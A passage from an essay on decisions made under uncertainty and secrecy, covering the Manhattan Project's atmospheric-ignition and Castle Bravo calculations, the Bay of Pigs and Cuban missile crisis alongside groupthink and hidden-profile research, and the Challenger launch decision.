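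They suggest working backwards from an acceptable risk to how small the unknown number would have to be. If the limit is three in a million and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 3 in 1,000. Someone then has to defend that claim, which is easier to discuss than a bare one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever people have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. These replies justify asking for more checks, but they do not show that any particular row of the table is correct.

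More checks can also shrink the leftover term if they do not all depend on the same assumptions. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva might create a dangerous black hole gave three separate reasons why it would not, each of which would hold even if the previous one failed. That is more persuasive than an extremely small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes one of these physicists citing probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far larger.

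The bomb scientists got a second reason of this kind when they tried to design a hydrogen bomb. In 1942 they had thought that a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but Bethe recalled that igniting it later proved very difficult. Deuterium fuses much more readily than the nitrogen in air, so this difficulty suggested that a bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

### A calculation that did go wrong

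On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Experiment in Annihilation* recounts that President Eisenhower admitted the result had "surprised and astonished" the scientists.

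The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and treated the heavier lithium-7 as inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, producing much more tritium than the designers had planned for. Ord notes that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6.

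The Bravo designers were some of the best weapons physicists in the world, and they had spent longer on Bravo than their predecessors had on ignition. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation was below 1%. His comparison is fair up to a point, but the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo designers were trying to make an accurate prediction and could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit, so most of their likely errors would have made the air look easier to ignite than it was.

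However, an upper limit does not help with a reaction missing from the list. The Bravo designers made the same mistake as the people who judged a car's starting problems from an incomplete fault tree and gave too little weight to what it left out. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the ignition study by Konopinski and his colleagues also omitted a reaction, the one between nitrogen and neutrons from the bomb, which produces radioactive carbon-14. That reaction could not set the air on fire, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

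### The race with Germany

In 1939 there were good reasons to fear a German bomb. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading theoretical physicist, had stayed in Germany. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission and then started a project in the war office. That August, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin when the Nazis took power, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt.

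Szilard and Fermi disagreed about what it meant to be cautious. Ord quotes Szilard's recollection that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would work and prepare for it. Applying Szilard's approach to a rival means assuming that the rival is as far ahead as he could be. This protects against surprise, but it also makes every delay seem more dangerous, including delays to reconsider whether the weapon is still necessary.

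The American project began slowly. According to Ord, the government spent about $15 million on it in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. In 1942, at about the time the large spending began, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Heisenberg that June and then supported the work on a modest scale. Small German groups kept trying to build a reactor until 1945, but never got one to sustain a chain reaction.

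*Are you really in a race?*, an essay written with rivalry over AI in mind, concludes that the Manhattan Project was a sprint based on a mistake. That judgment is too harsh for 1939 or even 1942, when Germany had a nuclear programme and the Allies did not know how far it had got. It is more justified for the later years. By early 1944, British intelligence officers had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof.

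Groves had helped set up a mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and look for German nuclear research. In November 1944, nearly eight months before the Trinity test, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind in Strasbourg. The papers showed that German work was still at an early stage and that Germany had no prospect of a bomb.

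### Who left and who stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, at the end of 1944. He had come with a group from Britain because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When James Chadwick, the head of the British group, told him the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home. He had also been shocked to hear Groves remark at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The authorities told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so he told them he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

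Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 account, he listed the reasons others had given him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use what they had made.

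Secrecy explains part of this, because few people at Los Alamos knew what Alsos had found. But everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and the work sped up after that. Japan was still fighting, and President Truman's upcoming meeting with Stalin at Potsdam set a new deadline. Oppenheimer later testified that he and his colleagues were under incredible pressure to carry out the test before the meeting. This pressure replaced the fear of a German bomb before anyone had paused to ask whether the project's original purpose still applied.

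### Challenge inside a secret project

Groves divided the project into compartments so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Oppenheimer resisted this at Los Alamos by holding regular meetings where scientists could discuss each other's problems. The ignition question shows that a technical objection could reach project leaders and be investigated even under wartime secrecy. Teller raised it in a small group, Oppenheimer took it to his superior, and able physicists worked on it before and after the test.

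Ord gives them credit for this but criticises the conditions. No outsider reviewed the calculations, and the people who made them badly wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that the project could have had a separate team analyse the problem from scratch, and appointed a "red team", a group whose job is to make the strongest case against going ahead. Either could have worked in secret. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, which may be why the question went on troubling Compton. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had ever raised the danger with civilian leaders. In Germany, Hitler did hear of the danger, at least by Speer's account. Speer said that Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the idea that the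 Earth might become a glowing star.

Scientists who questioned the use of the bomb had much less success. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They argued that the United States could not keep the secret for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

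Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Compton attached a note saying that the committee had failed to mention the lives the bomb might save. Within days, a panel of four scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The panel also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

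Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman, which 70 people at the Chicago laboratory had signed by 17 July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms. Szilard also sent a copy to Teller at Los Alamos. Teller declined to circulate it after talking to Oppenheimer, and replied that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show the public what a future war would mean. Szilard sent the petition to Truman through official channels, as Compton's office wanted. It went through Groves and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Germany. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The government kept the petition secret for more than a decade.

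Not every scientist at the laboratory agreed with the signatories. Compton had 150 of them polled in July, and 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26% preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The most popular answer was worded vaguely enough that officials could count it as support for bombing a city.

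Everyone involved wanted the right answer to the ignition question, since no one could gain from igniting the atmosphere. The Franck committee and the petitioners, by contrast, were asking their superiors to reconsider a purpose the superiors had already accepted. They had no audience outside the project, so they had no way to make anyone reply. But an audience might not have helped them, because in the summer of 1945 much of the American public would probably have favoured any weapon that promised to end the war.

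### What secrecy protected

There was a strong case for keeping the work secret while Germany might still have used it. In 1940 Szilard pressed Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. German scientists had ruled graphite out because their own measurements were wrong. They relied on heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. If Fermi had published, the Germans might have discovered their mistake. Szilard did not know about the mistake when he argued for silence, but he knew the measurements could help an enemy.

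Secrecy also let mistakes persist on the Allied side. Ord describes how the Americans assumed for two years that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle. British scientists had found the error and sent a report, but Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. They learned of it only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. The Soviet Union, an ally the secrecy was also meant to exclude, obtained detailed plans from spies such as Klaus Fuchs.

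The ignition question would have been easier to share than the design of a bomb. After the war, Bethe discussed it in public. Time magazine reported that he had assured a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely", and in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". That same month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to him about a planned underwater test. Bridgman admitted he was no expert on nuclear reactions, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked weak to an outsider. He warned that the public might turn against science if it later found out that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

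If anyone had published even a question about burning nitrogen during the war, German physicists would have learned that someone expected to produce enormous temperatures. But the project was already bringing in physicists from Britain and American universities, and its leaders could have asked a few more to check the calculation without telling them how to build a bomb.

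## The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

President John F. Kennedy and largely the same advisers made two decisions about Cuba, eighteen months apart. In April 1961 they let Cuban exiles invade the island, and Fidel Castro's army defeated them within three days. In October 1962 they discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there, and chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike. They had no precedent, because no nuclear power had confronted another over missiles so close to its own territory. The crisis ended without a war. The advisers worked in secret both times, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the second decision went better.

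### The invasion plan

Kennedy inherited the invasion plan from his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was training Cuban exiles in Guatemala to land in Cuba and set off a revolt against Castro. In the first version of the plan, they would land near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray mountains, where they could fight on as guerrillas if the landing failed.

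The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes how rushed the next steps were. A team sent to evaluate the force of about 1,000 men reported that Castro's troops would heavily outnumber it and that its supply arrangements were inadequate, but thought it could be ready by 1 April. On 11 March 1961 Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, argued that holding the force together beyond early April would be "infeasible". Kennedy was willing to go ahead, but he asked that day for a plan that would make American help less obvious. Four days later the CIA gave him a plan to land in a thinly populated swamp at the Bay of Pigs.

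The new site removed the escape route, because some 80 miles of swamp and hostile country lay between the beach and the mountains. In February the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had told Kennedy that the CIA and the Defense Department expected that, at worst, the invaders would reach the mountains, according to a National Security Archive chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, later admitted that he and his colleagues had not fully realised how far away the mountains now were, although a map would have shown the distance.

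The planners also expected that Cubans would rise up in support, that exile pilots would destroy Castro's air force on the ground, and that the world would believe the United States was not involved. People elsewhere in the government could have tested these assumptions, but few of them knew about the plan. Bissell's staff did not consult the CIA's own intelligence analysts. When the State Department's head of intelligence, Roger Hilsman, learned of the plan and asked to have his experts study it, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused.

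Castro knew more about the coming invasion than they did, because American newspapers had been reporting on the training camps since January. In early April *The New York Times* removed a reference to an imminent invasion from a front-page story. Kennedy later told one of the paper's editors that a fuller story would have saved the government from a colossal mistake.

The wish to hide the American role affected the fighting too. On 16 April, the night before the landing, Kennedy cancelled a second air raid because the first had made American involvement too obvious. Castro's remaining planes then sank ships carrying the invaders' ammunition. More than 100 of the invaders died, and Castro captured about 1,200. According to an internal CIA history, reliance on "plausible deniability", the government's ability to credibly deny its part, had made failure certain from 15 April.

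### Unspoken doubts

Several of Kennedy's advisers thought the invasion was a bad idea. Schlesinger told him so in a memo on 11 February, quoted in the A-Mark Foundation chronology. The memo warned that nobody could disguise American involvement and that the invasion would destroy foreign goodwill toward the new administration. But Schlesinger said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took him aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that Schlesinger should not push the matter further. Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, heard about the plan at a meeting he attended only because Rusk was abroad. He wrote Rusk a memo opposing it, and Rusk filed it away.

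Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke against the invasion in front of Kennedy on 4 April. None of the advisers openly sided with Fulbright.

Kennedy had not forbidden dissent. The A-Mark Foundation chronology notes that he asked Bundy twice in early February whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and that he wanted to hear about any that remained. Yet in a broadcast interview the following year, he recalled that the executive branch's advice had been unanimous and wrong (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962).

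Two weeks after the landing, Rusk assured senators that the relevant officials had considered every aspect and made no hasty last-minute decisions, according to the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961). His account is hard to reconcile with a plan drawn up in four days and an air raid cancelled the night before the landing. The senators had no record of the deliberations to check his account against.

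### Six days in October 1962

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962, and Bundy showed Kennedy the pictures on the morning of the 16th. Kennedy called together about fifteen people, who became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He secretly recorded their meetings in the White House. Almost none of the others knew, so they had no reason to hold back dissent because of the recording, as they might have if they had expected a transcript to be published. For meetings elsewhere, historians rely on notes and memories.

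On Tuesday they mostly discussed how large an air strike should be. Kennedy said in the first meeting that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. He was less sure whether to bomb Cuba's airfields as well, or to invade. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, and they might be ready in two weeks or less. That evening he described a blockade as a middle course. On the tape, Robert Kennedy wonders whether the United States could stage an incident as an excuse to invade, although his memoir presents him as an early opponent of an air strike.

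On Wednesday Kennedy kept to his public schedule, including a campaign trip to Connecticut, while his advisers argued without him. On Thursday new photographs showed sites for longer-range missiles. This strengthened the case for bombing, but George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, supported a blockade. Around midnight Kennedy sat alone and dictated a summary of the day, noting that opinion had moved from a strike to a blockade.

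Opinion among Kennedy's advisers moved back towards an attack on Friday. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, pressed Kennedy for a large attack, and General Curtis LeMay likened a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy then left to campaign in the Midwest. At the State Department, Bundy and others now favoured a strike, so the advisers split into two groups. One wrote up the case for a blockade and the other the case for bombing, and each had to say what might go wrong and how to respond. The groups then exchanged papers, criticised each other's and rewrote their own.

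Kennedy returned on Saturday, pretending to have a cold, and chose the blockade while keeping an air strike ready. On Sunday the general who would have commanded the strike told him that it might not destroy all the missiles. On Monday 22 October Kennedy briefed leaders of Congress. Several wanted stronger action, including Fulbright, who had opposed the 1961 invasion but now argued for invading Cuba. That evening Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

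### The case for deliberating in secret

Kennedy made the argument for secrecy in an interview that December. If his government had had to act on the Wednesday, within a day of seeing the photographs, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did".

The tapes support him, because they show that his first reaction was to bomb. If the news had broken on Tuesday, he would have faced demands for an immediate response three weeks before congressional elections, with Republicans already accusing him of weakness over Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could also have acted first. Delay was still risky, since the missiles were getting closer to being ready, but it was much less risky while the public and the Soviet government did not know what Kennedy knew.

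Secrecy also let people change their minds. Kennedy said in the interview that his advisers had often done so. If he had publicly promised on Tuesday to destroy the missiles, he would have found it very hard to settle for a blockade on Saturday.

His argument has weaknesses. He was judging his own decision seven weeks after it had succeeded, when outcome bias would have made it look better. He also claimed that the congressional leaders would probably have agreed with him if they had spent five days on the alternatives, but the Joint Chiefs had done that and still wanted to attack.

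The secret could not have lasted much longer either. By the weekend reporters had worked out much of the story, and Kennedy had to ask their newspapers to hold it. In the same interview, he called the press an invaluable check on his administration and said Khrushchev was at a terrific disadvantage without one.

The kind of secrecy also mattered. In 1962 Kennedy hid the crisis from the public and the Soviet government for six days, but he brought in experts on Soviet leaders and aerial photographs. In 1961 the CIA's planners kept their secret from the government's own experts. This secrecy gave the planners no extra time, because their deadline came from the operation itself.

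### Groupthink and its critics

After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis rejected stupidity as an answer, since the men involved were among the most talented ever to serve in an American government. He thought members of a close-knit group can come to want agreement more than a realistic look at the alternatives.

In Janis's theory, the main condition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outside advice, lacks a set way of examining options, or has a leader who pushes a favourite plan. Stress adds to the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better option than the one the leader wants.

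Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group cannot fail and do not question its morality. They explain away warnings and underestimate the enemy. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome views. Robert Kennedy's warning to Schlesinger at the party is the standard example of mindguarding.

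Janis recommended that the leader hold back his own view at first and ask everyone to look for faults. Separate groups should work on the same question. Members should consult trusted colleagues and invite outside experts, and someone should argue against whatever the group prefers. After reaching a decision, the group should meet again to raise any remaining doubts. ExComm did several of these things, but Janis used the missile crisis as a model of good practice when he developed the theory, so its success cannot also count as a test of the remedies.

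Later case studies have a similar problem. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compared the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Kennedy's decisions about Vietnam, and found that the cases with more signs of groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. Three cases is a small sample, and anyone looking for signs of groupthink in them already knows how they ended. Some of the signs, such as failing to examine alternatives, also count as signs of a poor process.

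In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. Much of this evidence did not fit Janis's account. Kramer thought Kennedy had worried more about politics than about harmony in the group. If Kennedy cancelled a plan started by Eisenhower, a famous general, opponents could call him soft on communism, and angry exiles could tell the newspapers. If Kramer is right, a devil's advocate in the Cabinet Room might have changed little, because Kennedy was already worrying about voters, even though they did not know he was making a decision.

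*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes another explanation, a "runaway norm" that escalated within the group. That explanation would fit a meeting in which nobody wants to look less tough than the previous speaker.

Laboratory tests have given the theory mixed support. Cohesion, the condition Janis emphasised most, has usually made little difference, but groups tend to consider fewer options when their leader states a preference early. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* examines why so little empirical research exists on an idea that textbook writers and journalists took up eagerly. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, also found few studies, though the number was growing, and valued the theory largely for the research it had stimulated.

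### When each member knows something different

A group can fail in a simpler way, without any wish for harmony, if members never mention what only they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, because he had twice as many good points as either of the others. In some groups every member read the complete descriptions, while in others each member read only part of them, although the four together had all the information. The table, which leaves out neutral facts, shows how dividing the information hid A's advantage in one version.

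| Candidate | In the full description | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good points, 4 bad | 2 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good points, 4 bad | 1 good point, 1 bad |

Each member knew two different good points about A, so the group could have discovered all eight. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The instructions warned participants that others might have information they lacked. When everyone had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18% of 38 groups when the information was split. In the version shown in the table, discussion increased the share of participants who mistakenly preferred B from 61% to 75%.

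Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, the chance that a fact known to n people comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. People also tend to recall and mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

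Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. In 17 of the groups with split information, they gave two members reasons to favour B and two members reasons to favour C, but these groups did no better. All seven groups that chose A despite the split information had, by chance, at least two members who already preferred him.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two of their main results. Groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The share of the discussion spent on such information was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25). Neither correlation shows that sharing information improves decisions, because abler groups may simply be better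 at both.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. If this figure compares odds, as such figures usually do, groups that succeed 83% of the time with full information would succeed about 38% of the time with a hidden profile.

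Sharing the facts does not always lead a group to the right decision. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged all their information, because people give too much weight to evidence for what they already prefer. In one experiment they describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. That supports Janis's advice that leaders should not state their preferences at the outset. But Kennedy told ExComm on the first day that he meant to destroy the missiles, and his advisers still came to favor a blockade. They had several more days to discuss it, and he was often out of the room.

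Other remedies have had mixed results. Minority dissent has improved both how groups share information and the decisions they reach. In a 1998 experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, making groups answerable to an outside audience improved neither. In their own studies, they asked groups to imagine that their decision had already failed and to explain why, which improved both.

More recently, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ideas together in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task in an online chat. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The model did not have the right answer. Of the groups with this help, 56.5% agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of those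 without it. The experiment cannot show which kind of message helped, and the participants were strangers making an imaginary hire, with no careers at stake. The result suggests that someone with no opinion on the question can improve a discussion by managing it.

A hidden profile explains only part of what went wrong in 1961. Schlesinger and Bowles had doubts that they could have raised more forcefully in the meetings, but the government's Cuba analysts never attended, so even a perfect discussion would have missed what they knew.

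### What ExComm did not know

Better discussion could not have supplied facts that nobody on the American side had. ExComm discussed invading Cuba without knowing that the Soviet Union had already brought nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons there for use against an invasion force. In its second week, ExComm learned of a rocket launcher that could fire nuclear warheads, but not that the warheads were in Cuba. American intelligence also estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were about 42,000. McNamara found out about the short-range weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992. Moscow had forbidden its commander to use them without permission, but nobody knows whether officers under attack would have obeyed.

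These weapons made an invasion far more dangerous than ExComm believed, and an air strike might well have led to one. The blockade therefore looks even better now than it did then, though for a reason its supporters did not have. Kennedy liked it for a more general reason, that it was a minimum first step which he could follow with stronger ones if it failed. Such a step leaves time to discover dangers that nobody has foreseen.

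ExComm had discussed the risk that the blockade would lead to a clash with Soviet submarines, but not the possibility that a submarine captain had a nuclear weapon. On 27 October the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the crew apparently never got the message. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo readied, before other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other accounts differ on how close he came to firing it.

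### The bargain over missiles in Turkey

The decision that helped end the crisis also involved a smaller group than ExComm. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm opposed a trade because it would look like abandoning an ally. Kennedy was more willing to compromise than ExComm, whose deliberations usually get the credit. On the tapes he keeps returning to the idea of a trade and says that most people would consider it reasonable.

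That evening President Kennedy met a few of his advisers, who agreed that Robert Kennedy should make a private offer to the Soviet ambassador. The United States would withdraw the Jupiters within a few months if the Soviet government kept the arrangement secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove his missiles from Cuba.

There was a serious argument for hiding the deal at the time, since an open trade might have split the Western alliance or led Khrushchev to demand more. But the president's circle kept hiding it long after the missiles had left Turkey. In 1989 the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to remove its explicit account of the bargain. By then Janis and many others had studied the crisis as a triumph of careful deliberation and firmness, without knowing what the president had given up. President Kennedy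 did not even tell Lyndon Johnson, who sat on ExComm as vice-president and later, as president, made the decisions about Vietnam.

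## The decision to launch Challenger

The people who decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger had far better evidence than Kennedy's advisers, who had no way of knowing about the nuclear warheads already in Cuba. Shuttles had flown 24 times, and engineers had recovered and inspected the boosters from all but one of those flights. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because cold weather was forecast. Thiokol's managers withdrew that advice before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

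### A seal that had to work within a fraction of a second

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which arrived at the launch site in segments. Workers stacked four segments to make each booster's motor. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside. Putty protected the O-rings from the heat.

At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts, with a secondary ring as backup. The designers expected the pressure to narrow the gap, but a 1977 test showed that the metal bent the other way and widened it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), Thiokol told NASA in August 1985 that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after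 330 milliseconds.

Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back into a widening gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed rubber rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, so the test could not predict exactly when a joint would fail, but it left little doubt that cold made the seal worse.

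After examining the wreckage and flight data, the Commission ruled out the payload and the orbiter as causes. It found burn damage around a joint near the bottom of the right booster, where leaking gas had damaged the shuttle's large fuel tank. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, according to the Commission findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The joint was at about 31°F.

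### The evening of 27 January

NASA had called off a launch earlier that day because of crosswinds. When Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard how cold the next morning would be, they asked to speak to NASA. The first telephone conference was at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, came away thinking Thiokol wanted a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz did not do so.

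A longer conference began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers presented about 14 charts, some handwritten. Their main evidence was a flight in January 1985 on which the rings were at 53°F, colder than on any other flight so far. Hot gas had passed the primary ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F.

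Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He objected that no launch rule mentioned the temperature of the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He is often quoted as asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words while urging people to think carefully, but he doubted that anyone in Utah had heard them. The complaint about waiting until April was exaggerated, because every earlier shuttle flight had met the proposed 53°F limit, including three in January or February.

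George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, declined to recommend a launch, then asked for five minutes to talk to his colleagues privately.

They talked for half an hour. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both gave up when they saw they were not persuading anyone. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the secondary ring would hold if the primary did not, and that a ring could seal even after losing much more rubber than any had lost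 in flight, although the tests of damaged rings had taken place at ordinary temperatures.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Later writers have often attributed this silence to groupthink. The Marshall managers had not heard the private discussion. At the launch site, Allan McDonald of Thiokol kept arguing for a delay and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

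Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, because they thought the matter was settled at their level. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the head of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain of command for the launch and did not pass the information on. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA, all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

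### The flights left out of the comparison

During the conference, someone pointed out that hot gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, which raised doubt about whether cold was to blame. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. NASA officials later defended their response by saying that the engineers' data "didn't hold together" (Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*).

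The people on the call were comparing flights that had damage. Seven flights had damage in the joints between segments, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and among these seven there is no clear trend linking damage to temperature. The trend appears only when the undamaged flights are included. The table uses the Commission's records and leaves out the flight whose boosters sank.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights inspected | Flights with damage between segments |
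|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, any four of the 23 flights would be equally likely to be the coldest. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, but only 35 ways to choose four from the seven that had damage. The probability that the four coldest flights would all have damage by chance is therefore 35 / 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

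In 1984 NASA doubled the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after the change. But even among the 15 flights checked at that pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only 2 of the 11 warm ones. Another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, had problems on 9 of the 19 warm flights, so anyone who counted all the joints together would have seen a weaker link between cold and damage.

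Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the same 23 flights to estimate the risk. They fitted a curve for the probability p that any one of the six primary rings between segments would be damaged at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t))

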